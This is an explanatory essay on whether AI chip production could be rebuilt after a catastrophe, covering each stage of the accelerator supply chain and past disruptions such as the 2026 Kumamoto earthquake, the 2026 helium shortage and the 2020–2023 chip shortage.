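# Could AI capability be rebuilt after a catastrophe that breaks chip supply chains?

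## What would have to be rebuilt

The most capable AI systems run on AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Making an accelerator takes several months and requires factories, machines and materials from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. At some stages, a single company does nearly all of the work. A war, an earthquake or a disaster that hit several continents could stop the supply. How quickly production could restart depends on which stages the disaster destroyed, how many of the people who understood them survived, and what counts as a recovery.

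### From design to data centre

An accelerator begins as a design file. Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design most of the world's accelerators, and none of them owns a leading-edge fab (a factory that makes the most advanced chips). Files are easy to copy, so the designs would probably survive almost any disaster. Moving them to another manufacturer is harder, because engineers fit each design to one company's manufacturing process. Getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, a newsletter article on the chip shortage.

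A wafer is a polished disc, usually 300 millimetres across, sliced from a single crystal of very pure silicon. Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan are the largest producers, and GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea supply most of the rest. Losing any one of those countries would reduce supply, but makers elsewhere would still know the process.

The next step is lithography, in which the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and a machine projects one layer of the circuit onto it from a patterned plate, the mask. Leading-edge chips, those made with the most advanced process in volume production at the time, need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for their finest layers. ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, is the only company that sells EUV machines. It delivered 48 in 2025, as the supply-chain newsletter Frontier | Winston reported in *ASML* (2026).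 Inside the machine, a laser produces the light by striking droplets of molten tin, 60,000 times a second in ASML's latest sources. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. The light reflects about eleven times, and each mirror returns at most 70% of what reaches it, so at most about 2% of the light remains. For coarser layers, fabs use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which Canon and Nikon of Japan sell in competition with ASML.

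After printing, etching machines remove material wherever the pattern leaves it exposed, and deposition machines add films of metal or insulator. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make most of these machines. The fab then coats the wafer again and starts the next layer. *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole sequence at hundreds of steps over several months.

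A new fab also needs equipment from companies other than ASML, and these companies make most of the industry's sales. The industry association SEMI (2026) counted $40.5 billion of chip-equipment billings worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts ASML's revenue forecast for the same quarter at €8.4 billion to €9.0 billion, roughly 25% of that total.

TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) runs most of the fabs that make accelerators. It had 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). That total includes old, cheap chips as well as new ones. For the "3 nm" to "5 nm" generations used in current accelerators (the names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip), the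 research institute Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90%. Vision of Humanity, a site of the Institute for Economics and Peace, still repeats an older figure of 92%, which refers to Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic capacity before 2024.

The industry analyst Cambou is wary of such numbers in *Three Misconceptions About the $402B Semiconductor Foundry Industry* (2026), with some reason. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did (TechInsights, *McClean Report May 2026*, 2026). TSMC's lead is mainly in volume and customers' trust, since other companies can also make such chips.

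Epoch AI estimates that AI accelerators used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025. Phones, PCs and networking chips took most of the rest. After a partial loss of chipmaking capacity, high prices or government orders could shift what survived to AI. Even the tenth of advanced capacity outside TSMC comes close to what AI used that year, but using it would require reworking chip designs for other companies' processes, and AI's share of advanced wafers is rising.

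Inspection machines check wafers for defects between fabrication steps. After the last step, electrical probes test each die, the small rectangle of silicon that will become one chip. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of the electrical testers. Much of the testing takes place in Taiwan, including for some wafers made elsewhere. According to Stratechery, chips from TSMC's Arizona plant go back to Taiwan for testing and packaging.

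A working processor die is of little use for AI without fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Three companies make it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% in the second quarter of 2026, so two South Korean firms held more than four fifths. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, according to a Korean news report, 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*. Bernstein based its estimates on export figures from three neighbouring provinces, South Chungcheong, North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, which suggests that the firms' HBM plants are close together.

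Memory has also become the most expensive part of an accelerator. It made up about two thirds of component cost by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and all three memory suppliers were effectively sold out.

Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one finished accelerator. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor die and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, so a recovering AI industry could not divert much of either from other users, as it could with advanced wafers.

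The last stage is the data centre, where an operator mounts accelerators in servers, connects them with fast networks, and supplies power and cooling. Early in 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said his customers' customers had told him to worry about silicon and leave power to them. By June he was describing bottlenecks in power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers, as Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*.

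Epoch AI estimates that fabs normally make an accelerator's processor dies about 16 weeks before it ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. If a disaster destroyed the fabs but spared the packaging plants, finished accelerators could keep arriving for some months, made from existing dies. If it destroyed the packaging plants but spared the fabs, shipments would stop in about half that time, and working dies would pile up unused.

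### Losing the fabs and losing the toolmakers

If a disaster destroyed fabs but spared the companies that equip them, rebuilding would mean putting up buildings, filling them with machines and getting the process working again. A leading-edge fab can cost more than $30 billion, according to Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*. Wei says construction takes two to three years, but that is TSMC's pace with experienced staff and normal trade.

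Delivering the machines could easily take longer than the building work. If the destroyed fabs had held 150 EUV machines, a number chosen only for illustration, ASML would need about three years to replace them at its 2025 rate, even if it supplied no other customers. It cannot speed up much at short notice because it depends on suppliers such as the optics maker Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, and heise online reports that it can raise output only gradually. *ASML Holding*, an unsigned company profile, gives about 18 months as the time needed to build one EUV machine.

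If the toolmakers were lost but the fabs survived, chip production would continue but could not expand. Machines can last a long time. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 says that nearly all of its PAS 5500 lithography systems, a model from the early 1990s, are still in active use. But keeping them running has taken a special programme, with redesigned electronics to replace parts that suppliers no longer make. It is much less clear how long an EUV fab could run without ASML's help, because the PAS 5500 is a far simpler machine and ASML has supported it throughout.

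ASML is mainly an integrator. It has 5,100 suppliers, and the hardest parts each have only one qualified source. The most important of these is Carl Zeiss SMT in Oberkochen, Germany, which makes the optics. A standard EUV mirror takes months to produce, and the larger mirrors for the newest machines take around a year each, according to Frontier | Winston. If Zeiss could not maintain or expand its capacity, ASML "would be materially unable to conduct its business", according to an ASML annual report quoted by the blog longform.social. A fire in Oberkochen might therefore limit how many new fabs could open for years afterwards, even if it damaged no existing ones.

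Losing ASML and its key suppliers together would mean developing EUV a second time. The original effort gives some idea of what that involves:

- In 1997 an American industry consortium began funding research at three national laboratories, at a cost of roughly $250 million.
- In 2001 the laboratories had a first full-field prototype.
- In 2010 ASML released its own first prototype, whose source gave one watt of EUV light, far too little for volume production.
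- In 2012 ASML could no longer pay for development alone, and Intel, TSMC and Samsung put in €3.85 billion for shares and €1.38 billion for research.
- In 2018 ASML shipped the first system for high-volume manufacturing.

EUV lithography took 21 years to develop with the world's industry intact. Rebuilding it could take more or less time. The people doing it would know that EUV works and which approach won, and that alone should save a great deal of time, since much of the original effort went into finding that out. They would also have papers and patents to read, and perhaps surviving machines to take apart. But the first developers could buy any laser, vacuum pump or motor they needed from a healthy supplier and had rich customers waiting, and the rebuilders might have neither. Which effect is larger depends on how much else the disaster destroyed.

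### Tacit knowledge

Survivors with a fab's manuals, machines and design files would still lack its staff's tacit knowledge, the skills that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. In a fab, this knowledge matters most for yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

A chip production line can turn out mostly scrap even when every step looks nearly perfect. Suppose a process has 500 steps, and each step independently has a 99% chance of leaving a given chip undamaged. Fewer than one chip in a hundred would work. If the chance at each step were 99.9%, about 61% of chips would work, and at 99.99%, about 95% would. These numbers don't describe an actual fab, because real defects cluster and some steps matter far more than others.

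Engineers raise yield by changing a gas flow, a temperature or an exposure time at one step, but the feedback is slow because they see the effect many steps later. ASML says that its newest electron-beam inspection machine can give them results up to a month and a half earlier than electrical tests at the end of the line. Engineers record some of what they learn in recipes and databases. Much of it, though, is judgement, such as knowing which of several plausible causes to check first or how to handle the quirks of a particular machine, and this tends to stay with the people who did the work.

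Samsung is a useful case because it already has the machines, the money and decades of experience. Its 2 nm chip reached the market in early 2026, yet in September Counterpoint Research's *Global semiconductor foundry market share* still described improving the yield of that process as the major target for Samsung's foundry.

Toolmakers have the same problem. ASML reports that engineers with the expertise it needs are scarce and typically cannot be hired from other industries, and that even existing staff take longer to learn its products as they become more complex. Its PAS 5500 programme is partly meant to cope with the "loss of domain knowledge" as experienced engineers retire. The work includes recovering documentation and reverse-engineering the company's own parts. ASML has to do this even though it is prosperous and never stopped supporting the machine. Much more knowledge would presumably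 be lost in a disaster that killed or scattered the engineers.

### Three tests of recovery

"Recovery" could mean at least three things here, and they differ enormously in how many chips they require.

The most modest goal is to keep today's AI running, which we can call the running test. The trained models already exist as files, so passing this test takes working accelerators, electricity, and enough new chips or spare parts to make up for failures. If, for illustration, 5% of accelerators failed each year, the industry would need to make one new accelerator a year for every twenty in use. The existing stock might be enough for a while without any new production.

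The training test asks for more: the recovering industry must make enough chips to train a model equal to the last frontier model, that is, the most capable model from before the disaster. The computing that a training run requires is roughly

number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in actual use × time.

This test depends on total computation, so fewer or slower chips can meet it by running for longer, up to a point. In principle, 25,000 accelerators running for a year do as much arithmetic as 100,000 running for three months. A small industry could reach the required total over several years, as long as its chips lasted. Better training methods would lower that total, and losing the researchers who knew the old methods would raise it.

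The growth test is the hardest. It is met when computing power again grows at its earlier rate. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, a stock of 100 needs five new ones a year to meet the running test. If the stock had been doubling every year, meeting the growth test would take 105 new ones in the first year and 210 in the second.

Packaging capacity shows how fast the real industry was growing. Epoch AI uses estimates of CoWoS capacity of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. An industry that rebuilt the packaging capacity of late 2023 would have about a ninth of the capacity expected for late 2026. It might do well on the running test but still be far from passing the growth test.

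### Three sizes of disaster

The smallest case is the loss of a single fab, a single supplier's plant, or a single material such as helium. The rest of the supply chain still works, and engineers from unaffected plants can travel to help. The effect can still be large, because some sites, such as Zeiss's optics plant in Oberkochen, are much harder to replace than one fab among dozens.

A regional loss takes out chip making in one area while the rest of the world keeps working. Losing Taiwan would remove most leading-edge fabs and most CoWoS packaging, and losing South Korea would remove most HBM production. In either case, ASML, Zeiss and the American and Japanese toolmakers could still supply machines, and the chip designers would still have their files and money. The missing part would be the workers who knew how to run those fabs, unless many of them got out.

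A global catastrophe, such as a large nuclear war, damages industry, trade and population on several continents at once. Basic infrastructure and food production would have to recover before fabs could be rebuilt, because a fab needs steady electricity, very pure water and chemicals, and thousands of engineers who can be spared from growing food and repairing the grid. The companies that make chipmaking tools, and their suppliers, might also be gone. Even accelerators that survived intact might be unusable for lack of power.

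An estimate of recovery time means little without both the test for recovery and the size of the loss. If ASML's Veldhoven site were lost but every fab survived, there would at first be nothing to recover from by the running test, and little by the training test, because the fabs would keep making accelerators with the machines they have. By the growth test, the delay could be many years, depending on how fast ASML's surviving staff and suppliers could set up elsewhere. If TSMC's packaging plants were lost instead, existing accelerators would keep running, but the training and growth tests would both fail within months, even though packaging accounts for a small part of a chip's cost. So someone who says chip making would recover in three years may not disagree with someone who says thirty. The first may be thinking of replacing fabs after a regional loss, and the second of returning to the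 old growth rate after a nuclear war.

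## Disasters and shortages that have already hit chip making

Earthquakes, fires, power cuts and wars have interrupted chip production, and chipmakers usually announce when a damaged plant restarts and when it is back to normal. These announcements are the best evidence on recovery from the smallest disasters, the loss of a single plant or material. Most of the plants recovered within weeks. Whether recovery from a larger disaster would be as fast depends on what made these recoveries fast.

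### Damage to single sites

On 28 July 2026 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto, a prefecture in southern Japan where many chip companies have plants. The shaking reached 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale, in the two worst-hit places, and "5 upper" at TSMC's fab in Kikuyo, as Chen reported in *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto* (2026). At 5 upper, people have trouble standing without something to hold.

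TSMC said on the night of the earthquake that employees at its Kumamoto fab were safe and the plant's structure was intact, according to Focus Taiwan's *Employees safe, Kumamoto fab structure unaffected by earthquake* (2026). It still had to stop production, because shaking that leaves a building unharmed can put the machines inside out of alignment. TSMC needed several days to find out what the shaking had done to the machines, according to a Korean news report, 김 (2026), *日 강진에 멈춘 TSMC 구마모토 1공장, 생산 정상화…반도체 공장 속속 재개*. The fab was running normally by 3 August, six days after the quake. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue* (2026) expected little effect on the company's sales.

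Some of its neighbours took longer. Sony began a staged restart of its image-sensor plant, also in Kikuyo, on 4 August and expected it to reach its earlier level by mid-August, according to Evertiq's *Sony Semiconductor returns to full operations at Kumamoto facility* (2026). Renesas, which makes many of the world's car chips, had two plants near the epicentre. Its Nishiki plant restarted on the evening after the quake and was back at full capacity on 31 July, according to the company's *UPDATE 3* (2026). Its Kawashiri plant took until 23 August, according to Renesas' *Update 5 (FINAL)* (2026).

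The table compares these plants with earlier cases. All times run from the day of the disaster.

| Site | Cause | First output | Full output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabs in Hsinchu, Taiwan | Magnitude 7.6 earthquake and power loss, September 1999 | Under a week | About 2 weeks at most fabs |
| Renesas, Naka, Japan | Magnitude 9 earthquake, March 2011 | About 2½ months | About 6½ months |
| Samsung, Austin, Texas | Power cut during a freeze, February 2021 | Staged over several weeks | About 6 weeks |
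| Renesas, Naka, Japan | Fire, March 2021 | 29 days | 97 days |
| Renesas, Kawashiri, Japan | Lightning and a voltage drop, July 2022 | Not announced | 6 days |
| TSMC fabs in Taiwan | Magnitude 7.2 earthquake, April 2024 | Over 70% of machines within 10 hours | 3 days |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan | Magnitude 7.1 earthquake, July 2026 | Within 6 days | 6 days |
| Sony, Kumamoto, Japan | Same earthquake | 7 days | About 2½ weeks (company forecast) |
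| Renesas, Nishiki, Japan | Same earthquake | 1 day | 3 days |
| Renesas, Kawashiri, Japan | Same earthquake | 7 days | 26 days |

Deliveries from Renesas's Kumamoto plants return to normal later than the "full output" figures in the table suggest, because Renesas counts the wafers it feeds into the line, and a wafer takes weeks or months to become finished chips. Stopping a line can also spoil the wafers already on it. The lightning strike at Kawashiri in 2022 caused only a momentary voltage drop, and the plant was back at full capacity in six days, but Renesas lost about a week's production, partly because the drop damaged unfinished wafers, according to SemiMedia's *Renesas* (2022).

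Recovery time seems to depend mainly on how many machines the company has to repair or replace, and much less on the size of the earthquake. After the April 2024 earthquake, TSMC had to check and recalibrate thousands of machines across Taiwan, but it reported no damage to its most critical ones, including the EUV machines, and finished in three days. The 2021 fire at Naka burned only a small part of one building, but it destroyed machines. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) dates the return to full production to 24 June, more than three months later.

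TSMC built its Kumamoto fab for older processes that do not need EUV machines, so the earthquake there did not test them. The 2024 earthquake is better evidence, and it is encouraging. But no leading-edge fab lost a large share of its equipment in either earthquake. The longest recovery in the table, at Naka in 2011, took a little over half a year, but the building there was still standing, and replacing a whole fab would take years.

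### Why the plants restarted quickly

At most of these sites, the staff survived and the buildings had little structural damage. Renesas (2026) said it had evacuated all its Kumamoto employees without injury, and engineers were inspecting the cleanrooms the next morning. The people who knew how each machine behaved could return to work as soon as the building was safe. A disaster that killed these workers would be a different problem, closer to the losses of manufacturing skills that historians have studied.

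Power and water matter almost as much. The day after the Kumamoto earthquake, TSMC said that both were working at its fab and that it had enough raw materials, according to 凤凰网's *日本熊本地震后 当地半导体厂正陆续恢复生产* (2026). In Taiwan in 1999, fabs had to wait for grid power to return. In Texas in 2021, the city of Austin cut power to fabs to save electricity for homes. The fabs had suffered no earthquake or fire, but restarting them took more than a month.

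Fabs also need help from toolmakers to restart. Tokyo Electron, one of the largest, closed its two factories in Kumamoto for safety checks after the earthquake. It found no serious damage and began restarting production on 3 August, as 凤凰网 reported. If the damage had been worse, nearby fabs would have had to wait for their supplier to recover.

The largest known rescue was at Naka in 2011. The plant supplied a large share of the world's car microcontrollers, the small processors that run engines, brakes and windows, so carmakers had a strong reason to send their own people. *Shock-Proofing the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Yusuf, 2022) describes "a global effort" in which some 80,000 workers took part. The figure probably counts daily attendances, so someone who worked there for 30 days counts 30 times. Over the two and a half months to the restart, that averages about a thousand people a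 day, which is plausible for one site.

After the 2021 fire, Renesas also made some of the missing chips at other plants, and toolmakers put its replacement machines ahead of other orders. Both kinds of help would be limited if many fabs were damaged at once. If an earthquake did as much damage to 20 fabs as the 2011 earthquake did to Naka, repairing them all at the same speed would take about 20,000 people a day. Many of them would have to be specialists in the same few kinds of machine, and toolmakers could not put every customer first.

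### The helium shock of 2026

Even an undamaged fab may have to stop if it runs out of a material. The most serious recent case is helium, a gas that conducts heat very well and reacts with almost nothing. During etching, fabs blow helium over the back of the wafer to keep its temperature even. They also use it to find leaks and to flush away toxic residue after washing wafers with chemicals. EUV machines need it for cooling.

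Helium comes mostly from natural gas fields. Producers separate it from the gas at very low temperatures, and only a few countries do this on a large scale. The United States is the largest producer, followed by Qatar, which supplies about 30% of the world's helium.

Current chip-making processes have no workable substitute for helium in cooling wafers, a South Korean semiconductor professor told Chan for *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (2026). Neon might work, but a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) thought it could cost 10,000 times as much. The practical choices are to find another supplier, use less helium, or capture and clean the gas for reuse. Several Chinese companies are developing systems that recover up to 98% of it, according to James in *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*.

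On 2 March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drone attacks led Qatar's state gas company to halt production at Ras Laffan, the plant that makes all of the country's helium. Two days later it declared force majeure, a legal notice that events outside its control kept it from supplying customers. Iran struck the plant again on 18 and 19 March. The company said this damage would take years to repair and would cut its annual helium exports by 14%. The rest of the lost supply was due to the shutdown and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf.

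Asian chipmakers were badly exposed. South Korea bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar. Hsiao reported in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026) that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Taiwan also depends on imported natural gas for much of its electricity.

Helium is hard to stockpile. Suppliers ship it as a liquid in insulated containers that stay cold enough for 35 to 48 days, after which the helium warms up and escapes through safety valves. The consultant Phil Kornbluth told Chan that the war had trapped about 200 of these containers in the Middle East. They cost about $1 million each, so the industry keeps few spares. The market research firm IDTechEx estimates that stored helium leaks at about 1% a day. At that rate a fab would have about 55% of its supply left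 after two months and 16% after six.

Even so, the South Korean professor thought Samsung and SK hynix probably had several months of helium in stock. The companies may store helium better than that leakage rate implies, or the estimate may include gas that suppliers were holding for them. Neither company would give Chan a figure.

#### Warnings and forecasts

In March, journalists and analysts disagreed about what would happen next. The two weeks in one widely shared headline, Slashdot's *Qatar Helium Shutdown Puts Chip Supply Chain On a Two-Week Clock*, came from Kornbluth's remark that gas distributors might have to start moving their equipment if the outage lasted longer than that. He did not mean that fabs would stop after two weeks. He expected the shortage to arrive some weeks later, because shipments loaded before the war were still on their way to Asia.

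Industry executives told Reuters that the helium shortage had begun to affect some production, Baptista reported on 26 March in *Helium shortage has started impacting tech supply chains* (2026). The credit-rating agency Fitch warned that chipmakers could face tighter rationing if the disruption outlasted their stocks, potentially after about six weeks, according to IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*. As late as June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, described helium as an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips, Zafar reported in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (2026).

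Others expected little effect. TSMC said in March that it did not expect a significant impact, and SK hynix said there was almost no chance of one. In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) predicted no severe disruption, because the leading chipmakers had reserves and recycling equipment and could easily outbid other buyers.

Hutcheson (2026), an industry analyst at TechInsights, makes the most detailed optimistic argument in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, which looks at chip sales after nine earlier disasters. In the year after a disaster, worldwide sales were on average less than 1% above their five-year moving average. The number of chips sold was also slightly above its average, so higher prices alone do not explain the result. Hutcheson concedes that the small increases could be noise but argues that sales did not collapse.

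This is good evidence that the industry as a whole can absorb a local disaster. It is weaker evidence about particular customers, since worldwide sales can hold steady while one group of buyers cannot get enough chips. The nine disasters were also far smaller than the loss of Taiwan would be.

#### What happened to prices and output

Prices rose, but not enough to matter much to chipmakers. Spot prices, for immediate delivery, had doubled by 21 March, but only about 2% of helium is normally sold that way, because most buyers have long contracts. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced an average increase of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). Fitch puts helium at roughly 0.5% to 1% of the cost of making chips, so a 30% increase would add at most 0.3% to that cost. TechInsights later reported that, after the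 first quarter, the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin in each remaining quarter of 2026.

Supply routes changed quickly, and by mid-July the United States had become the largest source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). American producers had large storage facilities and spare export capacity, according to *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru, 2026). In late March the French gas company Air Liquide had also opened a plant near the Taiwanese port of Taichung to help chipmakers find other sources.

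Chipmakers also had the advantage of priority, because suppliers ration scarce helium by importance and put chipmakers and hospitals near the front of the queue. If, for illustration, chipmakers used a quarter of the world's helium, other users such as welders and balloon sellers could absorb all of a 30% cut, leaving every fab with its normal supply. In practice, suppliers did not protect chipmakers completely. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller manufacturer in Minnesota, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

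Russia introduced temporary controls on helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, read the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risk to ease soon. The United States, whose exports were keeping Asian fabs supplied, had finished selling off its federal helium reserve in 2024. In October 2026 the Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026).

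By early November, eight months after the shutdown, there were no reports of a fab closing for lack of helium. A chemistry professor told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. According to TrendForce, contract chipmakers' revenue was nearly $53.5 billion in the second quarter, although that figure reflects high prices as well as the number of chips.

The optimists have been right about output so far, but the evidence comes largely from the chipmakers themselves, and a fab that lost a few per cent of its production would have little reason to announce it. The executives who spoke to Reuters in March may have been describing losses of that kind. The shortage also had not ended. gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026) reported on 10 November that exports of liquefied natural gas had partly recovered. Rahman (2026), in *Qatar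 LNG exports hit highest level since war began*, reported that exports for the whole month were heading for their highest level since the war began. More gas processing should allow more helium production, but helium travels in different containers, so its exports may not have recovered at the same rate.

Asian chipmakers have also replaced their dependence on Qatari helium with dependence on American helium (Wang, 2026, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*). A long interruption in American supply while Qatar's was still reduced would be much harder to absorb than either loss alone.

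### Neon and high-purity quartz

The helium shock resembled an earlier scare over neon. DUV lithography machines get their light from lasers filled mostly with neon, and even the most advanced fabs use DUV for many layers. Steelworks produce crude neon as a by-product when they separate oxygen from air, and specialist companies then purify it. Before Russia's invasion in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, supplied roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped production within weeks of the invasion.

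Neon prices rose several times over after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Yusuf lists the shortage among the war's effects on the chip supply chain. But no major fab is known to have closed because of it. Chipmakers had built up stocks and found other suppliers after a price spike in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. After the invasion, they adjusted their lasers to use less neon, recycled more of it, and bought from China, where large steelworks could supply the crude gas. South Korean companies also began making their own.

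Both gases cost little compared with the chips they help to make, and other countries also produced them. Neon was probably the easier problem, because it comes from air and any country with large air-separation plants can learn to purify it, while helium production depends on having the right gas fields.

High-purity quartz is a more worrying case in principle, because much of the world's best natural quartz for the crucibles used to make silicon wafers comes from one small town, Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Wafer makers melt silicon in these crucibles before drawing it into a crystal, and impurities in the quartz would contaminate the silicon. Sibelco and The Quartz Corp run the town's mines. Common estimates of the town's share range from 70% to 90%, though they do not all measure the same thing.

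Hurricane Helene flooded the area in late September 2024, and both companies stopped work. Sibelco restarted production about two weeks later, and The Quartz Corp also resumed that autumn. The mines were damaged less than the roads, power lines and railway around them, and customers had stocks of quartz and finished crucibles. Wafer production continued without a known interruption, although commentators had warned of a threat to the whole chip industry.

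The storm therefore showed that the industry could manage without deliveries from Spruce Pine for at least a few weeks, but not whether it could cope with a permanent loss. If the loss were permanent, wafer makers could turn to synthetic quartz, which is very pure but more expensive, or to deposits in other countries, which usually need more purification. Expanding either source enough to replace most of Spruce Pine's output would presumably take years. In the meantime, wafer makers might accept lower-quality crucibles and discard more silicon.

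### Photoresist and packaging film

Manufactured chemicals pose a different problem, because having the raw materials is not enough. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines expose, and Japanese companies dominate the market. Yusuf names JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, and Tokyo Ohka is another leading producer. Each resist is a mixture tuned to a particular light source and manufacturing process, so a fab that changes supplier has to test the new resist and adjust its recipes, which can take months. Most resists also expire within about a year, so a fab cannot stockpile a ten-year supply.

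One bad batch of a chemical can disrupt chip production even when nothing is wrong with the factory, its machines or its staff. In January 2019, TSMC had to scrap tens of thousands of wafers because a supplier had delivered a batch of photoresist containing an unexpected compound. TSMC estimated the lost revenue that quarter at about $550 million.

Later that year, the Japanese government tightened controls on exports of EUV photoresist and two other materials to South Korea during a political dispute. South Korean fabs kept running. Samsung reportedly obtained some resist from Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR had a joint venture, and Japan continued to approve some shipments. As with helium, the chipmakers found another source, but this one still relied on Japanese knowledge, so losing the Japanese companies' chemists and formulas would be more serious than losing access to Japanese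 ports.

The insulating film used in chip packaging has even fewer suppliers. A processor sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the computer, and thin layers of the film separate the layers of wiring inside that board. Nearly all of the film for high-performance processors comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that developed it from its work on amino acid chemistry. Other companies make similar films, but before switching to one, a substrate maker has to prove that it will not crack or come loose after years of heating and cooling.

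Substrates were scarce in 2021 and 2022, mainly because their makers had too little factory capacity. Film supply was less of a constraint, so the industry has not yet had to manage without Ajinomoto. The closest precedent may be one of Hutcheson's nine disasters, which removed half of the world's capacity for a packaging material. This was probably the July 1993 explosion at Sumitomo Chemical's plant in Niihama, Japan, which made a resin used to seal chips. Memory prices jumped, but stocks and other resin makers filled the gap. The comparison is rough because the resin was a simpler product with more potential suppliers than today's film.

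### The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023

The chip industry looks resilient in the cases so far, but the shortage that followed the start of the Covid pandemic shows how badly its customers can fare even when the industry is doing well. Chipmakers' worldwide revenue rose to almost $560 billion in 2021, according to Yusuf. They shipped more chips than ever before, but demand had grown faster than supply.

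Carmakers cancelled many of their chip orders in early 2020 because they expected sales to collapse. At the same time, people working from home bought laptops and other electronics, and fabs gave the free capacity to the companies that made those devices. When car sales recovered later that year, the carmakers had to wait behind other customers. A new wafer order takes months to fill, and the carmakers had kept small inventories to save money.

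The shortage then worsened when the freeze in Texas closed NXP and Infineon plants and the fire at Naka hit Renesas. All three companies are among the largest makers of car chips. Worried customers also ordered more than they needed, or placed the same order with several suppliers, so fabs could no longer tell how large the real shortage was.

A missing one-dollar part can hold up a $30,000 car. If a carmaker is 10% short of one essential chip and has no stock or substitute, it will finish 10% fewer cars, even with plenty of every other part. In September 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the chip shortage would cost carmakers 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in sales that year. Makers of household appliances and electronics also cut production. Yusuf cites an estimate of up to $500 billion in total losses worldwide, nearly as much as the chip industry's annual revenue,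 and says the shortage contributed to inflation.

Most of the chips that carmakers lacked were old designs. Chipmakers had little reason to build new fabs for cheap, low-profit products, so the shortage of these chips lasted longest. Demand for phones and PCs fell in 2022, which freed some capacity, but some carmakers were still short of particular chips in 2023.

The shortage slowed the construction of new capacity, because machines that make chips also contain chips. Toolmakers reported in 2021 and 2022 that missing components were delaying deliveries to fabs. ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, told investors about an industrial company that had bought washing machines to take out their chips. An AI data centre has the same weakness, because its operator may have all the accelerators it ordered but be unable to use them without power-control chips or network parts that cost a few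 dollars each.

### Help from an intact world

Every recovery described here drew on people, materials or factories outside the damaged area. Workers from other companies repaired Naka, American helium replaced Qatari helium, and crews from elsewhere in the United States helped to reopen the roads around Spruce Pine. Customers could pay high prices because the rest of the economy was working normally. The recovery times in the table reflect this help, and there is no way to subtract its effect. These times are probably close to the minimum for each kind of damage.

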